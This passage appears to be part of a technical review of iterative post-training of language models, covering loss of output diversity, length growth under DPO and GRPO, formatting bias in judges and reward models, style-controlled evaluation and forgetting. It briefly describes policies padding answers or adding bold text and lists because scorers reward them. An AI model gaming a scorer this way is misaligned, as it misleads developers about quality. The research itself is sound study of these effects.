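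To test the models on unfamiliar problems, the team trained them on GSM8K and tested them on algebra from MATH. Repeated SFT and the alternating method reduced accuracy. DPO increased it, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. The team took this to mean that DPO had improved the model on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The relative gap can't establish that, because it can widen without accuracy falling on the hard problems. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and stays at 10% on the hardest, the gap widens from 75% to 80%.

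In a test with Llama-2-70B, the model's answers also lost variety, but it got better at the unfamiliar problems, so less variety doesn't always mean worse generalisation.

### Entropy and pass@k under further training

Reinforcement learning can narrow a policy without a separate filtering step. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which RL makes successful attempts more likely, so the policy explores less and finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of them.

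Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tracked how this affects the range of problems a model solves. In one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. They found similar trade-offs in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

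Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, at least one of the base model's solutions was sound. On Minerva, RL led the model to solve many problems almost every time, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved.

Narrowing can also stop a model from learning during RL. Like Xiaomi's method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, compares each reward with the group average. The policy therefore learns nothing from a group of identical attempts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports such a case in a model that had gone through its SFT data almost six times. Between RL steps 50 and 200, its entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats and its pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6%.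 Pass@1 also fell, so the narrowing did not improve accuracy in this case. By step 400, pass@10 had recovered only to 33.1%.

Those results come from single RL runs. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) repeated rejection sampling and SFT with Qwen3-4B. The model had to write small text-processing programs from examples, and an exact checker decided which programs entered the next round's data. Pass@8 rose every round. In one series, the gain shrank from 6.4 points to 2.3 on the easier test set but grew from 3.2 to 3.9 on the harder one. Given 64 attempts, the original model beat the trained one in all four series. The trained model therefore solved a smaller range of problems, but it had not settled on one solution to each, since the number of different correct programs in the training data grew.

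#### Narrowing without selection

A policy's answers can also lose variety when nobody filters them. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions and then train on every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. The entropy of its answers fell from 0.293 nats in the first set to 0.117 in the fifth.

In theory, training on a model's own samples should not push it in any direction on average, because

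$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Two ordinary settings broke this rule. The team trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. The team also used top-p sampling, which here kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. When one token had at least 95% by itself, the model always chose it. This happened at 73% of tokens in the original model and 90% after five rounds.

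Training on each answer only once prevented most of the narrowing. When Sumit and colleagues also turned off top-p sampling, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first set of answers and 0.296 in the fifth, though they ran this version only once. A developer could easily blame the scorer for a loss of variety that came from top-p sampling and repeated training on the same answers.

Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only slightly in the standard loop, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This drop matters for any pipeline that uses confidence to decide which answers to keep.

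### When variety survives or its loss is harmless

RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics. Pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests, but on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, it rose from 34% to 51%, and pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

The team's explanation is that pass@k depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in $k$ attempts. Raising a success rate from 30% to 90% makes no visible difference to pass@1024, which is already near 100%. Raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 increases pass@1024 from 10% to 87%. RL therefore widens coverage if it strengthens methods that rarely work, and narrows coverage if it suppresses them. The outcome depends partly on the training data. Adding programming problems to the mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change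 on a programming test.

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to group solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

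Strozzi cites stronger counter-evidence from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer on a varied set of tasks, with a KL penalty and resets of the reference policy. This training raised pass@k at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved some problems that the base model had never solved.

The training method also matters. Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and, separately, with rejection sampling that kept the shortest correct answer out of eight.

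| | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy (nats) | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in different final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Pass@1 after training | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 after training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 after training | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Part of the extra variety under rejection sampling was a wider range of wrong answers, and pass@1 ended slightly below the starting model's. But GRPO's correct solutions were also more alike, with 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences. Pass@8 and pass@32 barely showed this difference.

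*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares variety among all answers with variety among correct ones to separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. It uses checkpoints from every post-training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on HumanEval, a programming test, so nearly all the loss there came from removing mistakes. They accounted for 38% on another programming test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

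On story prompts, the variety of wording rose sharply while the stories became more alike in meaning, so word counts would not have shown much of the loss. The effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so each story was better, but a reader who asked for several would notice they were alike. The reasoning version of Olmo also lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values, where no correct answer could justify the loss.

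Lost variety also makes majority votes less informative, which affects self-labelling methods that rely on them. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Majority voting raised the score by 15 points for the model whose correct answers were twice as varied as the other's, and by seven points for the other model.

### Restoring variety between rounds

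#### Sampling temperature

The simplest control is sampling temperature, $T$. It changes each token's probability from $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. Meta had to readjust this setting as it trained Llama 2-Chat, because each update changed how varied the answers were at a given temperature. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3. With an outdated setting, the answers would have been more alike and the best of them less of an improvement on the rest.

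Raising the temperature still made the model's answers to creative requests, such as writing a poem, more varied, but its answers to factual questions stayed nearly the same. This is mostly good, since a question about a country's capital needs only one answer.

Raising the sampling temperature cannot fully reverse the effects of training, because it also makes nonsense tokens more likely. Suppose training cuts a useful token's probability from 10% to 1% and puts nearly all the rest on one alternative. Restoring the useful token to 10% takes a temperature of about 2.1, which also raises a nonsense token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 270. When Yue and colleagues raised their RL model's temperature to match the base model's entropy, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explained only part of the lost coverage.

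#### Entropy and diversity rewards

Developers can also reward entropy during training. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, an entropy bonus kept 86% of the entropy per round, compared with 80% in the standard loop. Training on each answer once, without a bonus, kept 94%.

More entropy is not always better. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports unstable RL runs in which entropy rose sharply just as reward collapsed. Suppressing the updates that would raise entropy the most made training more stable, while suppressing those that would lower it the most made the collapse happen sooner. A fixed entropy bonus could therefore make such a run worse.

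A KL penalty does not reliably preserve variety. Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001 and got similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128 than without it. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models had enough attempts.

A diversity reward gives the policy a higher reward for writing answers that differ from one another. The measure of difference matters, because the Olmo results suggest that a policy could satisfy a reward for distinct n-grams by rephrasing the same idea. Rewarding different methods is harder to exploit but needs a scorer that can recognise them. Some tasks need that kind of variety. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a model that learned from its own sampled demonstrations covered fewer concepts than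 models trained with the other methods tested, and it failed on most of the harder graph problems, which required varied attempts.

Problems that a model writes for its own training also need variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds diversity mechanisms to a Challenger and Solver loop like R-Zero's. Over five rounds, the Solver's success rate on the first round's problems rose from 47.5% to 60.5%, and the new problems generally became harder. These results don't establish how much of the improvement came from the diversity mechanisms.

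#### Several checkpoints and outside answers

Sampling from several checkpoints, as Anthropic did with its weekly snapshots, widens the pool of answers. In the top-half example, if developers in round 2 draw equally from the original policy and the round 1 policy, the kept half has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.36, but a mean of 1.12 instead of 1.28. If later rounds use only the newest policy, the eventual cap rises only from 2.01 to 2.03. Older checkpoints are therefore useful mainly if they produce kinds of good answers that the newest one no longer produces.

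*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) gives indirect support for using several models. With the total amount of data fixed, a single model did best for the first two or three rounds of training on its own outputs. Over ten rounds, four models that each trained on a quarter of the pooled outputs did better than a single model, and the best number of models increased with the number of rounds. The models were small and old, and were tested on how well they predicted text. Checkpoints from one run would also be more alike than models trained on separate data.

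Combining weights is another option. Strozzi cites earlier work in which interpolating between model weights reduced the loss of pass@k.

Answers from outside the loop, including human-written ones, can supply the kinds of answers the policy no longer writes. Olmo's chat model started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which had lost 62% of the base model's variety. SFT on data from a wider range of sources typically recovered about 40% of that loss, although the chat model lost variety again during DPO. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses outside help more selectively, giving teacher guidance on a small number of problems the policy always fails so that RL has some successes to reinforce. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did.

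## Growth in length and changes in formatting

Answers often become longer over repeated rounds of preference training, even as they lose variety. On AlpacaEval 2, the average answer from the self-rewarding model that Yuan and colleagues trained grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round of DPO and 2,552 after two. Extra length is a fault when the policy pads its answers because padding raises the score, but not when the added text makes an answer more complete.

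### Why answers get longer

People tend to prefer the longer of two answers, and GPT-4's preference is stronger. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, and all of them weighed length differently from people.

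Training can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a large increase in length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human comparisons. The preferred answers were 5% longer than the rejected ones in one set and 8% longer in the other, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

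Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace part of this growth to DPO's loss. They note that a longer answer has a lower total probability, and that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer. That argument is incomplete because training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. In terms of the weights, the loss pushes the log-probabilities of the two answers equally hard in opposite directions.

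A simpler explanation is that an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If an update raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 nat and a 300-token answer gains 3. When the better answer is longer, training can therefore lower the loss quickly by making its tokens more likely. When the worse answer is longer, training can lower the loss by making that answer less likely, but this doesn't necessarily teach the model to write short answers.

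Repeated rounds compound the growth, because each round starts from the longer answers that the previous one produced. If the chosen answers are always 30% longer than the policy's average, and the next policy matches their length, an average of 1,000 characters grows to 1,300, then 1,690, then 2,197 over three rounds.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) saw faster growth than this in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, once with a length penalty and once without, using a fixed reward model to compare answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a rule that favoured shorter answers when scores were close. The table shows average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, in characters.

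| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
| Reward model, no length penalty | 1,376 | 2,058 | not stated | about 5,600 | – |
| Reward model, penalty from round 2 | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | – |
| Self-rewarding with length rule, Llama-3-8B | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |

Without the penalty, the answers grew by an average of 65% per round after the first round, and the longest ones contained meaningless repetition. The reference policy changed every round, as in the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues.

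### Length-regularised DPO

Park and colleagues derived a version of DPO that charges the policy $\alpha$ reward points for every token. The policy now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The best policy has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$:

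$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the original reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Annotators' choices still follow $r$, so this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The last term cancels, leaving the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m + \alpha \ell), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \ell = |y_c| - |y_r|.$$

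Let $m$ be the preference margin from ordinary DPO and $\ell$ the length margin. The size of each pair's update is proportional to its gradient weight, $\sigma(-(\beta m + \alpha\ell))$. Suppose $\beta m$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.01.

| Length of the better answer | $\alpha\ell$ | $\beta m + \alpha\ell$ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the worse answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 200 tokens longer | 2 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
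| 200 tokens shorter | −2 | −1.5 | 0.82 |

The model learns nearly 11 times as much from the pair in which the better answer is shorter. When the better answer is longer, the loss attributes most of the preference to length, so the model has little left to learn.

The penalty per token is the same whether or not the tokens are useful. If annotators choose one answer over another 73% of the time, its reward is one point higher. If it is also 200 tokens longer, its penalty is two points higher, so the best policy shifts towards the shorter answer even though most annotators prefer the longer one. Developers have to tune $\alpha$ to avoid this, and one value may not suit both simple questions and requests for detailed explanations.

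#### Results from 2024

With GPT-4 as the judge, Park and colleagues found that the length penalty shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate at the same $\beta$. It also let them use a smaller $\beta$, which normally makes answers longer. At about the same average length, models with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than models with a large $\beta$ and no penalty. The penalised models also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model, so limiting KL is a poor substitute for controlling length directly.

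Liu, Zhou and colleagues applied the method over several rounds. They left the penalty out of the first round because their model still wrote shorter answers than the leaderboard's top models, which wrote about 2,000 characters per answer. From the second round they set $\alpha$ to 0.02. The table compares the results on AlpacaEval 2 with those on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, and MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten.

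| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Three rounds of training with the penalty gave clearly better results than three rounds without it, except on the raw win rate, which favours longer responses. But the model trained with the penalty still scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard than the one-round model. The large gains on AlpacaEval 2 therefore overstate how much the extra rounds helped.

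*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controlled length by changing how it chose training pairs, leaving the loss unchanged. It took the shortest answer with a score near the top as the better one and the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the worse one. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the setting $\rho$ is 0.1, any score above 4.8 counts as near the top.

Switching the rule off for only the fourth round of self-rewarding raised the average length from 2,005 to 2,063 characters and the raw win rate from 35.4% to 36.1%, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 35.5% to 34.7%. In the full method, the model also compares its own judgements, and the first two rounds use these comparisons to train it to judge answers better. The team had to raise $\rho$ to 0.4 to keep this method's answers near 2,000 characters, so a setting that works for one training loop may be too weak for another.

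The length desensitisation method of Liu, Bai and colleagues gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If the shorter answer has $k$ tokens, the log-probability of the longer one becomes

$$\sum_{t \le k} \log p_t + a \sum_{t > k} \log p_t, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. Setting $a = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $a = 0$ ignores the extra tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO lengthened answers from 326 to 393 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.3% to 40.2%. With $a = 0.5$, answers shortened to 308 tokens and the win rate reached 44.0%. Ignoring the extra tokens completely worked less well, which suggests that they contained some of what made the better answers better. The team tested only one round of training, so these results don't establish how well the method works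 over several.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections for length bias often go too far and make the trained model worse. Its test of reward models uses mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong one. The aim is a reward model that never prefers the wrong answer because of length, which is more sensible than making scores independent of length everywhere.

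### Longer reasoning under reinforcement learning

A model that reasons step by step can use extra tokens to try another method or check its work, so longer reasoning can produce more correct answers. Developers may therefore want long reasoning even when they want a short final answer. But some training methods lengthen reasoning for other reasons.

One of these is in the loss of GRPO, the RL method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Leaving out some details, GRPO maximises

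$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The factor $1/|y_i|$ spreads each attempt's advantage $A_i$ over its tokens. Suppose half of the attempts are correct, so that every wrong attempt has an advantage of −1. Each token of a 500-token wrong attempt gets a weight of −0.002, and each token of a 5,000-token wrong attempt gets −0.0002. Training therefore discourages long mistakes less, token for token, than short ones. Among correct attempts it favours the short ones.

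The net effect on length depends on how often the policy succeeds. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), high accuracy tends to shorten answers and low accuracy to lengthen them. The paper describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad attempts roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that accepts or rejects updates one whole answer at a time, and proposes a loss that removes the dependence on length.

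Direct measurements of the bias in GRPO are limited. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a later GRPO checkpoint on 100 school mathematics problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. This fits the theory, but the increase is small, and the two checkpoints may have failed on different problems.

#### Changes to the loss

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", is a 2025 fix that removes the division by each answer's length, so every token of a wrong attempt gets the same weight. It also removes the division by $s$, since that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. *What Broke & Why* recommends this fix when answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve. The fix makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). DAPO, a 2025 method that shares its name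 with a mathematics training set, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

GSPO's correction for answers from a slightly older policy also depends on length. The exact correction is $W$, the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. GSPO instead uses $W^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, to limit extreme values. If every token has become 1% more likely, $W$ is about 2.7 for a 100-token answer and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token answer, but GSPO gives both a correction of 1.01. *ReSPO* (2026) limits extreme values by applying the same function of $W$ at every length. This introduces some bias but makes training more stable.

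#### Length penalties

Developers can also include length in the reward, but a simple penalty interacts badly with GRPO's group average. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) considers a reward of $1 - \gamma|y|$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $q$ of attempts is correct, and the correct ones have an average length of $\bar L$, then before division by $s$ the advantage of a correct answer is

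$$A = (1-q) - \gamma\,(|y| - q\bar L).$$

The formula compares the answer's length with $q\bar L$ instead of $\bar L$. If a quarter of the attempts are correct and the correct ones average 1,000 tokens, the formula penalises a correct answer of exactly 1,000 tokens as if it were 750 tokens too long. The excess is greatest on the hardest problems, where long reasoning is most likely to be useful. The paper argues that the comparison should use only the correct answers.

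Two of the methods compared in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) address this. One compares the length of each correct answer with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem, and the other adjusts the strength of the penalty based on the policy's accuracy on that problem.

Without a length penalty, answers can become shorter or longer during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about sound. With plain GRPO, the model's answers shrank almost to nothing as it learned to skip the reasoning. When the team used its own reward without a length penalty, the answers grew until training became unstable. Adding the penalty kept the length steady.

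When developers reuse RL outputs for SFT, they usually keep only correct answers. Padding that appears mainly in wrong answers then stays out of the next round's data, although the model can still produce it if training continues from the same checkpoint. Needlessly long correct answers enter the data unless developers filter for length, for example by keeping the shortest correct answer to each problem.

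### Lists, bold text and stock phrases

Formatting is easier to change than content, so if a scorer favors certain formatting, adding it is an easy way for the policy to raise its score. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 86.8%, and the one with a list 75.8%. Reward models varied more, and one preferred bold text 95.5% of the time but emoji only 15%.

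A small amount of data can make a reward model favour bold text or lists. Researchers trained a reward model on about 72,000 comparisons, then repeated the training with roughly 500 extra pairs in which the better answer had bold text and the worse one did not. The reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same amount of data favouring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, using four reward models to choose the pairs. Every resulting policy used more bold text and more lists than the original model, including the one whose reward model was trained without the extra pairs.

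Over several rounds, a format can become so common that both answers in nearly every pair use it. A new reward model trained on those pairs then can't learn that plain text is sometimes better.

Formatting can also drift without a scorer. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text for ten generations. Connecting words and phrases became 2.3 times as common as in the first generation's text, hedging 1.4 times and em dashes 1.3 times. Exclamation marks fell to 1% of their original rate and question marks to 8%. Most of the change came in the first four generations.

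#### How released models differ

Comparisons with human text confirm that released models overuse some formats. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that headers were on average 16,853% more common in the output of 13 models than in human text. That average is misleading because most of it comes from one model, OLMo-2-Instruct, which had an increase of 209,675%. The other 12 averaged an increase of about 785%, or nearly nine times the human rate. Em dashes were much less common than in human text, despite their reputation as a sign of AI writing.

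Em dash use and formatting can increase in one model version and decrease in a later one. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4o used 4.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 10.6, and the later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. Headings, lists and bold text rose from 5.4 per 1,000 words in GPT-4o to 6.3 in GPT-4.1, then fell to zero in GPT-5.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so no single rate is normal.

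Instructions can hide some of these habits. Headings, lists and bold text almost disappeared from every model's essays when Freeburg asked for plain paragraphs. But GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, and 3.9 even when told not to use them.

Meanwhile, other habits have grown. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) had models rewrite paragraphs from research papers and counted the claims they weakened or withdrew. GPT models softened a clearly larger share of claims from GPT-5.2 onwards, and GPT-6 Astra softened the largest share. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both added more phrases of the form "X, not Y" when they revised a text after a critical review.

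It is hard to say how much of this comes from preference training. *Antislop* (2025) found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 98.5% of 67 models, so some habits are common across the industry. Shared pretraining data, similar annotator preferences and training on other models' outputs could all produce that pattern. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies phrases that correct or restate themselves for emphasis, describes their link to preference training as inferential. Earlier work on words such as "delve" found results consistent with a role for RLHF but could not confirm it. OpenAI could trace its goblins to a particular reward because it had access to its own training data, which outside researchers lack.

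Human text is also becoming a less reliable standard. Research papers from 2026 use "rather than" nearly as often as Claude models do, possibly because many authors now write with a model's help.

### Length- and style-controlled evaluation

If judges prefer long and heavily formatted answers, an evaluation that uses those judges will reward the same habits as training. Length-controlled evaluation tries to correct for the preference for length. AlpacaEval 2 fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates what the win rate would be if they were equally long.

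The Chatbot Arena website uses a similar method called style control. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' strengths, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in feature $f$, such as length or the number of headers, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature predicts a vote. The controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

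When LMSYS (2024) adjusted its Chatbot Arena rankings for response length and formatting, a method it called style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and positive tone. Length predicted votes much better than headers did, with a coefficient of 0.238 compared with 0.029.

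*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people vote between two models' answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning after controlling for other formatting, and 11% higher odds after also controlling for length and language. The full set of controls moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but this doesn't prove that the new ranking is more accurate.

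The team then compared the rankings with seven capability tests that do not depend on votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with every test, though none of the differences was statistically clear. With the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 with formatting controlled and 0.64 with all the controls. Better models may organise their answers better, in which case the controls remove part of what makes them good. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and controlled rankings side by side.

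Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 30% when users voted after one message and by 7% when they voted after several. Most votes come after one message, so a reward model trained on them may overstate how much regular users value formatting. The difference could also come from the kinds of people and questions that lead to longer conversations.

A more serious limit for repeated training is that controlling for length misses some of the problems that come with longer answers. In the experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, training without a length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.6% after one round to 45.5% after three. By then the answers were nearly three times as long and contained meaningless repetition, and the scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench had fallen. A developer who looked only at the length-controlled win rate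 would have kept the third model.

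## Skills lost in later rounds

Later versions of a model can lose abilities that earlier versions had. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat V3 only on V2's answers. V3 improved overall, but the team noticed from reading its poems that it had become worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta reported that adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem and brought large improvements, but it published no figures. Meta also used more comparisons and better reward models for the later versions, so it is unclear how much the old answers contributed.

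An example shows why training on old answers could help. Suppose each version of a model reproduces only 80% of the good rhymes in its training data. The table compares training each version only on the previous version's answers with training it on an equal mix of the original data and the answers of all earlier versions.

| Good rhymes remaining | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
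|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answers only | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| Equal mix of everything so far | 80% | 72% | 67% | 64% |

Replay slows the loss here but doesn't stop it. Picking the best answers from the pool, as Meta did, should work better than an equal mix, as long as the reward model scores good rhymes above bad ones.

### Overwritten, hidden or traded away

Researchers call the loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting. A score can fall because training has overwritten a skill, or because the model still has the skill but no longer uses it in response to an ordinary prompt. Developers may also have accepted the loss to gain something else, for example by rewarding short answers over detailed ones.

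The first step in telling these apart is to find out what the model now gets wrong. Average scores hide this because newly learned answers cancel out forgotten ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. If accuracy on a test rises from 70% to 73%, the model may have learned the answers to 15% of the questions and forgotten the answers to another 12%.

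Some of those losses are luck, since a model that guesses both times may be right only the first time. With $k$ options per question and accuracy $a$ before training and $a'$ after, the expected share of lucky losses is

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

With four options, this is 2.7% in the example, which leaves about 9.3% as real forgetting.

The team applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of models and training. Instruction tuning and reasoning training usually caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some apparent losses were formatting errors. Models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Their answers may have been correct, but the automatic scoring could not find them.

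Brief retraining is a stronger test of whether knowledge has been lost. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then on another, then retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Retraining could not have restored lost knowledge of the half it left out. Accuracy on that half was near 100% when retraining began within the first 150 steps of the second task, and still 96% when it began at the end.

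Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that forgotten facts can return without the model being retrained on them. They taught a small model two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then trained it on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

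To explain this, the team built a simpler model that represents the subject of each fact as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all the facts and $e_i$ is specific to one. Early in training on the new facts, the internal state $h$ of every old fact changes at approximately the same rate,

$$\dot h = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

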